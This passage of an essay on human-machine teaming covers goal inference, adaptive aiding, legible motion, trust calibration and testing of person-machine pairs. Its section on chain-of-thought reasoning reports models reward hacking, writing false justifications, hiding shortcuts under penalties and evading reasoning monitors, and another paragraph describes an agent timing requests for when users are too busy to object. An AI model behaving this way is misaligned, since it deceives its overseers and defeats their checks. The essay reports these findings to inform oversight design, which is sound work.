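A test-track experiment supports the objection. Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a highly reliable assisted car for about 30 minutes before it failed to avoid an obstacle, either a stationary car or a large bag. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of them (28 per cent) hit the obstacle while looking at it. They had seen it, but many apparently expected the car to deal with it. When researchers tested an automated car that asked drivers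 to take over before the same kind of event, nobody crashed. Drivers learned from the request that the car would not handle the obstacle, which they couldn't tell by watching the road.

A machine can track what a person knows by recording what that person has had a chance to learn. Suppose an autonomous wingman displays a new threat while the pilot is looking out of the cockpit. If the record shows that she never looked at the display, the wingman should assume that she does not know about the threat and alert her again. If she did look, she may still have misunderstood what she saw. An action that makes sense only if she knows about the threat is stronger evidence, and asking her to read back a critical message, as air traffic controllers do, gives better evidence still.

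DARPA studied this kind of inference in a programme called Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST). Researchers in the programme put teams of three people on a search-and-rescue mission in the video game *Minecraft*. In one study, the players left numbered markers for each other, but one player had a different key to what the numbers meant. She could read a marker as "no victim here" when her teammates meant the opposite. A machine watching the team had to infer each player's beliefs from where they went next.

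*Human Theory of Mind Inference in Search and Rescue Tasks* (2021) compared what human observers inferred about players in a search and rescue mission with what the players themselves reported thinking. Even experienced observers struggled. This suggests that designers shouldn't expect a machine to recover beliefs reliably from movement alone, or use observers' opinions as the standard for testing one. A correct inference also doesn't guarantee better teamwork, because the machine still has to tell the player about her mistake before she walks past a victim, and she has to believe it. A trial of such a system should therefore count victims rescued as well as beliefs correctly inferred.

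### Inferring a goal from an action

A machine can use Bayesian inference to estimate what a person wants. It starts with a list of possible goals and revises their probabilities as she acts. Each goal's probability after an action is proportional to its probability before the action, multiplied by the probability that someone with that goal would take it.

For example, a wingman may need to know whether its pilot is returning to base or circling back for another look at a target. From the mission plan and the fuel remaining, it gives a 30 per cent probability to returning and 70 per cent to another look. Then she turns south. Pilots who are going home turn south here 80 per cent of the time, and pilots who want another look do so 20 per cent of the time. The probability that she is going home becomes

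(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

The turn has made going home the more likely goal, but the wingman would still be wrong more than a third of the time if it acted on this alone. It could hold a position that suits both goals until her actions make her goal clearer.

The wingman can calculate correctly and still get the wrong answer if its list of goals is incomplete. Suppose that, before the turn, there is also a 10 per cent probability that the pilot is avoiding a storm, which reduces the probability of another look to 60 per cent. If pilots avoiding the storm turn south 90 per cent of the time, the same turn now makes the probability of going home only 53 per cent, and that of avoiding the storm 20 per cent. A designer can reserve some probability for "none of these", so that a run of surprising actions makes the machine less confident instead of leading it to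 choose the least bad explanation.

The wingman must also predict her next action, because the same goal can lead to different actions. With the original two goals, suppose 90 per cent of pilots going home descend within the next minute, and 30 per cent of pilots taking another look do so. The probability that she will descend is 0.63 × 0.9 + 0.37 × 0.3, or about 68 per cent. The wingman can keep clear of the airspace below her without determining which goal she has.

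Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell tested a similar idea in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015). Ten people used a joystick to steer a robot arm towards one of several objects. One version of the software helped only once it was confident which object the person wanted. The other helped from the start, with movements useful for several possible goals. People finished faster and used the joystick less with the second version, but they disagreed about which they preferred, and some missed having control. The study was small, and both versions inferred the person's goal, so it doesn't show how much inference helps compared with none.

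A robot arm that moves early may pull against the person's hand. Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming*, call this a tug-of-war and cite the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes as an example of where it can lead. When a person corrects the machine, the correction is usually better evidence of what they want than whatever led the machine to act. The simplest safeguard is a rule that explicit commands override inferred goals, except when a hazard named in the specification is present.

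### Help triggered by signs of overload

A machine can also take over or simplify part of the work when the person seems overloaded, which is called adaptive aiding. Cleland-Huang and colleagues propose that a system for controlling rescue drones should monitor its operators' workload and response times, using their inputs and possibly eye trackers or brain sensors. If operators begin to respond more slowly, the system could change the type and frequency of its alerts. Their paper is a design framework and doesn't test whether this improves rescues.

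In an experiment by Wilson and Russell (2007), operators controlled several simulated uncrewed aircraft while sensors recorded signals such as brain activity and heart rate. A neural network used these signals to detect high workload as it happened, and the system then made the task easier. Operators performed better with this aid than with no aid or with the same kind of aid given at random times. The comparison with random aid is more informative, since almost any help might improve performance on a hard task. The benefit was larger when the researchers set the level of difficulty for each operator individually instead of using a group average.

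Gupta and colleagues describe similar results from research on human teams, where automatic monitoring for excessive workload or insufficient training prompted members to shift tasks among themselves, which improved the team's performance.

These results come from simulations in which the researchers deliberately made overload frequent. In ordinary work overload may be rare, and false alarms will then outnumber correct ones. Suppose an operator is overloaded for 3 minutes in an hour, and a detector catches 90 per cent of overloaded minutes but also flags 10 per cent of normal ones. On average, it will flag 2.7 minutes correctly and 5.7 wrongly each hour. Two-thirds of the help will arrive when she doesn't need it, and each time the division of work will change while she is working. A designer can require the signal to persist before the machine acts, which delays help, or have the machine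 offer help that she can decline with one word.

Calibrating the detector to each operator reduces these errors but requires more intimate data from them. An employer could use records of mental workload to decide whom to promote. The EU's AI Act bans most systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. It doesn't treat fatigue as an emotion, so employers can still use fatigue monitors for pilots and drivers. A system that only has to detect whether an operator is overloaded now can delete the signals within minutes and never pass a score to a manager.

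### When an agent should ask

An AI agent built on a language model can often ask the person instead of guessing. A programmer can answer "Do you want to keep the old version?" in a few words, and a camera or heart-rate monitor could not have detected her preference. But each question interrupts her, and if the agent asks about everything, she ends up doing the work it was meant to do.

A question is worth asking when the expected cost of guessing wrong exceeds the cost of the interruption:

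*p* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong guess, and *c* is the loss from asking, including the time she needs to get back to her own work. The rule holds only if her answer will settle the matter. If her answer would settle it only half the time, the left-hand side should be halved.

Suppose a programmer tells an agent to remove an old login page. The agent guesses that she also wants the code behind the page deleted, but there is a 15 per cent chance that a phone app still needs that code. A wrong guess would take an hour to repair, while answering a question would take her five minutes. The expected repair time is 0.15 × 60, or nine minutes, so the agent should ask. If searching the phone app's code reduces the chance of error to 5 per cent, the expected repair time falls to three minutes and the agent should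 go ahead. But if a mistake would destroy customer records that take 20 hours to restore, the agent should ask even at a 1 per cent chance of error, because the expected repair time is 12 minutes.

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, set out a similar calculation in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example was LookOut, a program that read emails and estimated whether the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on the probability, it did nothing, asked the user or went ahead. The difficulty was, and still is, getting the probability right. An agent that estimates a 5 per cent chance of error when the true figure is 20 per cent will skip the question about the login page, although guessing loses 12 minutes on average.

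*Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that coding agents had trouble telling when a task description was incomplete, so they often failed to ask questions that would have helped. The researchers removed details from descriptions of real software problems and gave the agents a simulated user who had the full version. Interacting with this user improved performance on the incomplete descriptions by up to 74 per cent compared with working without interaction. The simulated user never tired of questions, so the result does not account for the burden they would place on a real person.

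Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users interrupted the agent in about 5 per cent of turns (a turn is the work the agent does between two user messages), and experienced users in about 9 per cent. But experienced users also let the agent run without approving each action in more than 40 per cent of sessions, compared with about 20 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from checking every step to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

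Those figures describe one company's product early in 2026, and they don't show whether the agent asked the right questions. A developer could check by sampling its questions and comparing each answer with what the agent would have done without it. If the answers almost never change its plan, the agent is asking too often. The developer could also sample moments when it didn't ask, to see how often it guessed wrong.

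How much a question disrupts the work depends as much on when the agent asks it as on what it asks. The agent can collect small questions and ask them together, ask before it starts a long job, or carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. In a very tightly coupled task, there may be no time to ask once the task has started. For example, a person and a robot carrying a table down a staircase have to settle who goes first before they lift it.

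A model that predicts when a programmer has time to answer also predicts when she is too busy to object. An agent whose training rewards approval could learn to make requests at those busy moments without being designed to. Gupta and colleagues expect the risk to vary with the agent's role, because a "coach" that nudges a team towards a goal may push harder than an assistant that adapts to its user. A specification can let an agent use its model of the person to postpone a question but forbid it from treating silence as approval. Testers can then make the same bad request at quiet and busy moments and compare how often people approve it.

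## Making the machine understandable to the person

The person has to understand the machine too. A programmer can't turn down a bad request from her AI agent, at a quiet moment or a busy one, unless she can tell what the agent is up to. She needs to know five things about it, and some of them change much faster than others. For a pilot with an uncrewed wingman, they might look like this:

| What the person must be able to tell | Example | How quickly it changes |
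|---|---|---|
| What the machine is doing | It is holding position two kilometres to the east | Seconds |
| What it will do next | It will turn north in ten seconds | Seconds |
| Why | It has detected a radar to the south | Minutes |
| How sure it is | The signal has a 30 per cent chance of coming from a ship | Minutes |
| Where it fails | It often mistakes ships' radars for air defences near a coast | Months, or whenever the software changes |

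The first two are the observability and predictability that the wingman's contract already requires. The last is too much to explain in flight, so pilots have to learn it beforehand through training and experience.

Showing everything at once can make a machine harder to oversee. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021), people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. Some saw how the model worked, and others saw only its estimates. When the model used few inputs, people who saw its workings were better at predicting its output. But seeing the workings also made people worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. A designer should therefore start from the person's next decision and show only what bears on it.

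### Predictable and legible motion

A machine can also show what it is going to do by the way it moves, which costs the person no reading at all. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, separate two properties that people often treat as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer expects when she already knows the goal. It is legible if it lets her work out the goal early, from the first part of the movement. The two depend on different conditional probabilities:

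- Predictability depends on P(path | goal), how likely she thinks the whole path is, given the goal.
- Legibility depends on P(goal | path so far), how likely she thinks the true goal is, given what she has seen. The score averages this probability over the movement and gives the early part more weight.

The second inference is the one the wingman made when its pilot turned south, but with the roles reversed. The person infers the machine's goal from its movement, and the machine can choose a movement that makes that goal easier to infer.

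Suppose a robot arm is reaching for the right-hand cup of a pair. The cups stand 20 centimetres apart, and the line between them is 60 centimetres in front of the hand. At first, an observer thinks each cup is equally likely to be the target. She also expects short paths, so each extra 3.5 centimetres (a figure invented for this example) halves the probability she gives to a path. The robot can go straight to the cup, or swing 10 centimetres further to the right on the way before coming back in.

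| Path | Length | Probability of the path, compared with the straight one | Probability of the right-hand cup, halfway there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 60.8 cm | 1 | 65% |
| Out to the right, then in | 64.0 cm | 0.54 | 85% |

Halfway along the straight path, the hand is 30.4 centimetres from the right-hand cup and 33.5 from the left-hand one, so it could plausibly be reaching for either. Halfway along the wider path, it is 30.4 centimetres from the right-hand cup and 39 from the left-hand one, and hardly anyone reaching for the left-hand cup would have gone that way. The wider path is about half as predictable, but it makes the goal much clearer.

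The better path depends on what the person already knows. If she asked for the right-hand cup, the robot should go straight to it. If she is about to pick up a cup herself and doesn't know which one the robot is reaching for, the wider path could prevent a collision.

In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limit how much their software can exaggerate a robot's movement. Exaggeration within that limit helped people who were new to the robot recognise its goal, but going further confused them and made them less confident about what it intended. A hand that swings half a metre to the right looks as if it is reaching for something else or has malfunctioned. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015), a trial in which people worked alongside a robot suggested that predictable and legible motion improved task performance and people's trust and comfort.

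The researchers worked with robot motion, but a coding agent also chooses the order in which it does things. An agent that has to delete an old login page could start by listing the files it plans to delete, so the programmer can object at once. If it first reads 20 files that almost any plan would need, she learns nothing about its goal for several minutes.

### Calibrated trust

A person who can follow what a machine is doing still has to decide when to rely on it. Her trust is calibrated when her reliance matches how reliable the machine is in the situation at hand. Average reliance can hide a lot, as two imaginary operators show. Each works through 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right:

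| | Machine is right (80 cases) | Machine is wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Person relies on it | Justified reliance: Ann 64, Beth 76 | Over-reliance: Ann 16, Beth 4 |
| Person doesn't rely on it | Under-reliance: Ann 16, Beth 4 | Justified rejection: Ann 4, Beth 16 |

Both women accept 80 recommendations, which matches the machine's average reliability. But Ann's choices are unrelated to whether the machine is right, while Beth's usually depend on it. A questionnaire about trust probably wouldn't distinguish them, and neither would a count of how often each one accepted. An evaluator has to count acceptances and rejections separately for correct and incorrect recommendations.

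### Did the route planner's users comply when they should have?

The route-planner experiment that Lyons and colleagues cite measured how often people accepted the planner's proposals. In *Influence of Culture, Transparency, Trust, and Degree of Automation on Automation Use* (2020), Chien, Lewis and colleagues recruited 360 students, 120 each in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey. The students had to keep five simulated uncrewed aircraft away from each other and from hazard areas while finding and attacking targets. In one version, the system asked for permission to re-route an aircraft, and the student could accept a new path without seeing it first, plot one by hand or do nothing. In another, a red square also marked where two aircraft were about to come too close.

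American and Turkish students accepted an average of 5.47 proposals without the marking and 13.18 with it. Taiwanese students went from 11.25 to 14.67, a rise of only 30 per cent, so the claim that acceptance doubled holds for two of the three groups. The Taiwanese students accepted unexplained proposals far more readily than the others, although they didn't rate the planner as more trustworthy than the Americans did. The groups also studied different subjects, so nationality may not fully explain the difference.

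Chien and colleagues don't report how often students accepted false alarms, so nobody can fill in the four cells from the published results. But about 10 per cent of the alerts were false, and the proposed paths always avoided the danger. Accepting every proposal would have kept the aircraft apart with only a few needless detours, yet acceptance ranged from 22 per cent (Turkish students without the marking) to 79 per cent (Taiwanese students with it). Most of the students' mistakes were therefore probably under-reliance, and almost anything that made them accept more proposals would have helped. Aircraft did spend the least time dangerously close together when students had both the proposal and the marking, but an instruction to click "accept" more often might have worked as well.

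The red square was also a weak check on the planner because it came from the same detector as the proposal. A false alarm would have drawn a square around a conflict that didn't exist, and a student could have caught the error only by estimating for herself whether the two aircraft would meet. A detector that was wrong half the time would have made a better test of whether the marking improved students' judgement or only made them more willing to agree.

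However, students with the markings let their aircraft spend more time inside hazard areas than students without them. Chien and colleagues think this happened partly because the red squares made conflicts between aircraft so conspicuous that students paid less attention to the hazards.

### Explanations and over-reliance

Other experiments have looked separately at right and wrong advice, with less encouraging results. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave people advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice helped, but explaining it did not help further. People who saw explanations were more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

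Fluent explanations from language models seem to make people rely on answers whether or not they are correct. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found, in an experiment with 308 people, that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the answer was no more accurate. People were better at judging whether answers were correct when the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence.

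Explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) showed this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Someone who has to solve a hard maze to check the AI's answer will often just accept it. If the explanation makes checking much easier, she is more likely to catch a mistake.

This explains much of the disagreement between studies and gives designers a goal. Suppose a coding agent reports that it fixed a login fault caused by an expired token. The programmer can judge only whether that sounds right. If the agent also supplies a test that failed before the change and passes now, she can run it in ten seconds. For the wingman, a sentence about a threat to the south is less useful than a symbol on the map that the pilot can compare with her own sensors. She also needs to find out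 afterwards whether the threat was real, to learn when to believe the wingman.

Developers have since replaced the models used in the 2025 experiments. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they probably also produce more persuasive arguments for the mistakes they do make, and people who rarely see errors get little practice at spotting them. Better models alone may therefore not fix over-reliance.

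### Updates that break a person's expectations

An update can invalidate what a person has learned about a machine's weaknesses. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues used a simple game in which people learned when to accept an AI's advice. They found that a more accurate version of the AI could reduce the team's performance if it failed in cases where people had learned to trust the old version.

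Imagine an inspector who checks 100 machine parts with an AI's help. The AI is right about all 80 painted parts and wrong about all 20 bare-metal ones. She has learned to ignore it on bare metal, where she gets 18 out of 20 right by herself. Then the supplier installs a better model:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Painted parts the AI gets right | 80 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Bare-metal parts the AI gets right | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
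| AI's accuracy alone | 80% | 90% |
| Pair's accuracy, if she keeps her old habits | 98% | 90% |

The AI has improved by ten percentage points, but the pair's performance has fallen by eight. The inspector may not notice for a long time, because the new errors are all on parts she no longer checks.

Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

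compatibility = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right)

The inspector's update has a compatibility of 72/80, or 90 per cent. A different model that got all 80 painted parts and 10 of the bare-metal ones right would have the same 90 per cent accuracy but 100 per cent compatibility, and the pair would still score 98. A buyer can't decide which update to install from accuracy alone.

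The researchers also tried ordinary retraining on three serious prediction tasks, including the risk that a hospital patient would die, and found that it didn't produce compatible updates. Updates became more compatible when they penalized new errors during training, though developers may have to give up some accuracy.

A company that rents a language model usually can't retrain it this way, and the supplier may replace it every few months. Two models with the same overall score can also fail very differently. According to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same score on its main index in October 2026, but measured hallucination rates of 15 per cent for Argon and 54 per cent for Astra. A user who kept her old checking habits would check too little after switching from Argon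 to Astra, and too much after switching the other way.

The company can still prepare for a change of model by keeping a collection of tasks that the old model handled well and that people have stopped checking, running the new model on them before the switch, and telling users what now fails. For the first few weeks, users should also check a sample of the work they had learned to accept. Updating in the middle of a job is a bad idea when the coupling is tight, because the new version may work in a different order or ask fewer questions, and the programmer will have planned around the old one. If the new model is very different, treating experienced users as beginners is safer.

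### When a model's written reasoning can be trusted

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and reading it often helps a person follow an agent. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reports that developers used it to find the step where a model had gone wrong, and objected when Google stopped showing it for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Massive Regression*, a user on Google's forum wrote that they had relied on the reasoning to catch the model misreading a request, and now expected to have to guess. These are complaints rather than measurements, but a misunderstood request is the kind of error a programmer can recognise in a few seconds.

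A model's written reasoning can also expose deliberate shortcuts. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, examines "reward hacking", in which a model earns a good score without doing the task properly. A second model that read a coding agent's reasoning could catch this far more effectively than one that saw only the agent's actions and outputs.

However, the model's written reasoning can be incomplete, as any account can. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reviews the evidence. In April 2025, Anthropic researchers slipped hints into test questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.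 Zaman and Srivastava argued in 2026 that it is too strict to call an explanation unfaithful because it omits the hint, since a hint can shape the written steps without being named. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed this test counted as faithful by other measures.

Training can make the omissions worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which developers accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

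Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26 per cent during the same run. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest while it was cheating more. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the model to mention them less. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. Google gives it as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and a buyer could reasonably ask other suppliers whether they do.

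Even complete reasoning can mislead its reader. Exame reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model checked records of another's work for violations. It missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI hasn't published the number of records or an explanation for the difference. The checker was a model, but Bansal and colleagues found a similar result in people, who accepted more wrong advice when it came with an explanation.

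A model's written reasoning is probably most informative when the task is too hard for the model to do without writing out the steps. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Argon can often evade a monitor that reads its reasoning, but does worse on hard tasks when it does. On easy tasks, a model can leave things out of its reasoning with little loss in performance.

A programmer can therefore use an agent's reasoning to find out whether the agent has misunderstood her, but she shouldn't treat it as a record of what the agent did. She has good grounds to investigate if the reasoning mentions a shortcut, but she learns very little if it doesn't. The record of actions should come from the software around the model, which can log every file the agent changed and every command it ran, so that the record doesn't rely on the model's account. When an agent reports that all the tests pass,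 for example, the screen should also show whether it edited the tests.

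## Setting up a test of the person and machine together

A programmer can have a complete record of what her agent did and still work badly with it. Testing only the agent or only her programming won't reveal this. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, observe that testers have concentrated on how well and how reliably a machine performs, and have paid less attention to how it works with its operators, although this can change the result.

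### Why separate tests aren't enough

In two crashes, a Tesla in its Autopilot mode drove into a stationary fire engine at more than 50 mph. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) explain the crashes in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a report from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the U.S. government. Radar in a moving car gives many false alarms about stationary objects, so the car ignored these signals and left the driver to avoid real obstacles. A test of the software alone could have confirmed that it worked as intended, and a test of drivers alone would have found that attentive people avoid parked fire engines. But both drivers were distracted, and people are bad at staying alert for long periods with nothing to do. Investigators hadn't finished their work when the report came out, so this explanation was likely but unconfirmed.

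A pair can also fail when both parties choose well. Suppose a radar lies ahead, and an aircraft can pass it safely to the north or to the south. The pilot goes north and her wingman goes south. Each would have passed a separate test, and either route would have worked if both had taken it, but now they are too far apart to protect each other.

Including a person in the test also multiplies the situations that testers have to consider. If a machine makes ten recommendations during a mission, each either right or wrong, there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible sequences. If a person accepts or rejects each recommendation, there are 4^10, or 1,048,576. That count still leaves out how long the person takes to decide, how busy they are and what they have learned from earlier mistakes.

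Sparrow and colleagues make the same argument about real systems. A machine with complex autonomy already has too many combinations of inputs, memory, mission and possible actions to test, and the number grows even faster when the machine shares perception or decisions with a person. Random sampling doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows how often each combination will occur in service. Testers can instead use simulation to find situations where a small change causes a large change in behaviour, then use their limited hours with real operators to test those situations.

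When a person and a machine share decisions, the plan for who does what, and when, also becomes part of the design. Their performance depends on the details of this plan, and the software limits which plans are possible. Sparrow and colleagues knew of no theory for predicting which plan would work, so they called for early experiments with real operators or close substitutes. Engineers traditionally finish a machine before training people to use it, but developers who wait that long may have to rewrite the software if the plan turns out to be wrong.

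In *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Zacharias (2021), then chief scientist of the Pentagon's operational test office, similarly recommended testing the person and the machine as one system and developing the test plan alongside the machine.

### The procedure

A test of the pair can follow seven steps:

| Step | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the mission and operating conditions | What counts as success, and where the result applies | How the pair performs under other conditions |
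| 2. Choose operators like the eventual users | How typical users perform | How people with different training would perform |
| 3. Compare the person alone, the machine alone and the pair | Whether working together helps | Why it helps or doesn't |
| 4. Vary workload, timing and familiarity | Where performance starts to fall | What happens in combinations nobody tried |
| 5. Disturb the pair on purpose | Whether it recovers from the chosen disturbances | How often they will happen in service |
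| 6. Move from simulation to live trials | Whether simulated results hold up in the real setting | The rate of very rare failures |
| 7. Retest after updates | Whether a change has broken something that worked | How habits will shift over the following months |

### Mission, conditions and operators

Testers should write down the mission, the conditions and the definition of success before the first trial. For the wingman, the mission might be to photograph a target and bring both aircraft home within two hours, by day or night, with up to three hostile radars in the area. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) illustrates why the conditions matter with the example of a surveillance aircraft that navigates by GPS and later has to fly in a war where GPS isn't available. A good result from the original test would be little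 evidence of how the aircraft would perform without GPS.

Developers shouldn't see the exact scenarios in advance. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires independent test data that has nothing in common with the training data and is never given to developers. The same precaution makes sense for scenarios with people in them. A supplier who knows that the second radar always appears in the east can tune the wingman to expect it there.

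The operators should resemble the eventual users in experience and training. Test pilots are convenient, but they may cope with a confusing display that ordinary squadron pilots could not use. Engineers who built the machine are even less suitable, because they know its quirks. Sparrow and colleagues advise finding operators well before the trials, to leave time for training and logistics.

Zacharias also recommends that people train with the machine before the test. Otherwise, the test may mostly measure how quickly they learn the controls. Testers should report the amount of practice with the result, because a score from pilots who had 20 hours doesn't apply to a squadron that will get two hours.

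### Person alone, machine alone and the pair

Testers also need to try the person and the machine separately to tell whether adding the other improves performance. Leaving out the machine's solo trials is a serious mistake, because pairs in published experiments have, on average, done worse than the better party working alone.

Testers need to define what it means for the person or the machine to work alone. The person should have the tools she uses today, so that the test doesn't overstate the machine's benefit. The machine should have whatever authority it needs to finish the job, even if safety or the law allows this only in a simulator. For tasks that can't be done alone, such as carrying a heavy table, testers can compare the pair with two people or with the arrangement that the machine would replace.

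Each operator should do some missions alone and some with the machine, so that nobody mistakes a difference between people for an effect of the machine. Half the operators should start alone and half with the machine, because people improve with practice and get tired. The missions should be equally hard but not identical.

Suppose pilots complete 68 per cent of missions alone, the wingman completes 75 per cent alone, and the pair completes 80 per cent. A supplier who compared only pilots with and without the wingman could advertise a gain of 12 percentage points. But the pair is only five points better than the wingman alone, and in a small trial a difference of that size could be due to chance.

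### Workload, timing and familiarity

Testers should deliberately vary the conditions in which a pair works, because an average score can hide the ones in which it fails. They can raise the pilot's workload with extra radio calls, or delay the wingman's messages by two seconds and then five to find the delay at which performance starts to fall. To test familiarity, they can run the same kind of mission in a pilot's first session, after several weeks of practice and after a month away.

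Sparrow and colleagues note that people check a machine's information against other sources at first, but do so less as their trust grows. A one-day trial therefore tests people when they are most careful.

A test may need to compare more than two settings of a condition, because the best one may fall between the extremes. Sparrow and colleagues describe an experiment in which people guided a convoy of robotic vehicles with help from a planning program called RoboLeader. In one version, the program only recommended a new route. In another, it added the reason, such as dense fog, and in the most detailed version it also reported when it had received that information. People and program together performed best with the middle version, while the most detailed one led to overload and over-reliance.

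The number of combinations of test conditions rises quickly. Three settings each for workload, timing and familiarity make 27 combinations, so a trial of 240 missions has only about nine missions per combination. That is enough to estimate the overall effect of workload, but not to judge any single combination. Testers should run extra missions for the combinations that worry them most, such as a heavy workload with late messages.

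### Perturbation tests

In a perturbation test, testers deliberately disturb something to see how the pair recovers. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a related method for software, failure path testing. Testers feed the software invalid inputs, slow down its network or limit its memory, then check that it recovers or at least fails safely. A test of the pair should also disturb the person and the link between the two. For the wingman, testers might try the following:

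| Disturbance | How testers create it | What a good recovery looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Lost link | Cut the radio for 20 seconds just after the wingman proposes a route | The wingman keeps to its existing route, the pilot stays clear of it, and both soon have the same plan again |
| Wrong machine | Feed the wingman a false radar signal | The pilot rejects the unnecessary route before the wingman turns |
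| Distracted person | Send a radio call and an engine warning as a bad route appears | The pilot still notices the route in time to reject it |

Testers can find more disturbances with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of hazard analysis that the guidebook recommends. It sorts unsafe control actions into four kinds:

- Nobody takes an action that the situation requires.
- Somebody takes an action that causes a hazard.
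- The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The action goes on too long or stops too soon.

Applying all four to the wingman's turn and to the pilot's rejection gives eight kinds of trouble to stage.

In a case reported in the guidebook, experts applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, but the experts found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. Some handovers between person and machine were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre for returning control to the person might not have been safe. Results depend heavily on who does the analysis, so another group of experts could have found more issues or fewer.

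A pilot's first encounter with a disturbance is also the most informative. Once she has seen the wingman react to a false signal, she will check the next signal more carefully than she would in service, where such errors might be months apart. Each pilot should therefore face only a few disturbances, scattered among ordinary missions, and testers should report the results from these disturbances separately from the overall score.

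### From simulation to live trials

Simulation comes first because it is cheap and nobody gets hurt. A simulated user, a program that stands in for the person, can fly thousands of missions overnight to identify situations worth testing with a real operator. Sparrow and colleagues also suggest having people imitate the machine in early experiments, so designers can try out a plan before anyone writes the software for it. Real operators can then work with the real software in a simulator, and later with the real machine.

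*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar progression for spacecraft, from simple simulations to more detailed ones, then tests with the flight processor, tests with other flight hardware, tests with robots that imitate the spacecraft's motion, and finally flight.

They want every stage to be "closed-loop", which means that the machine's decisions affect what happens to it next. Engineers who replay recorded data can check that the software runs, but not where its choices lead. A closed loop is just as important in a test with people, because a recording of a pilot can't react when the wingman does something new.

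The case study was a small satellite whose neural network had to point a sensor in a chosen direction while keeping it at least 45 degrees from the Sun. Before the flight, the team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests with the processor and eight with the hardware. The processor tests exposed an error in how pointing commands were calculated and showed that the satellite needed more time to settle between commands. When the team reran the ground tests with the satellite's actual starting position and motion, the results were much like its behavior in orbit.

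That is good evidence that engineers can prepare a machine for flight in stages, but it doesn't show that the same stages would prepare a person and machine to work together. Hobbs and colleagues describe how trials with operators could test displays and transfers of control, but they report no such trials in their case study. Engineers can also model a satellite's motion far more accurately than a tired pilot's reaction to an unexpected message.

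Live trials add real noise, fatigue and danger, so they need safeguards. The person who provides those safeguards is part of the test. The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had a safety driver on board, but video suggested the driver was distracted. Sparrow and colleagues thought this could be a failure of test planning, because the plan expected too much of the driver. A live trial should have protection that doesn't depend on one person's constant attention, such as closed airspace or separate software that blocks dangerous commands. If that software has to step in, testers should record the mission as a failure, because neither the person nor the machine being tested made the rescue.

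### Retesting after updates

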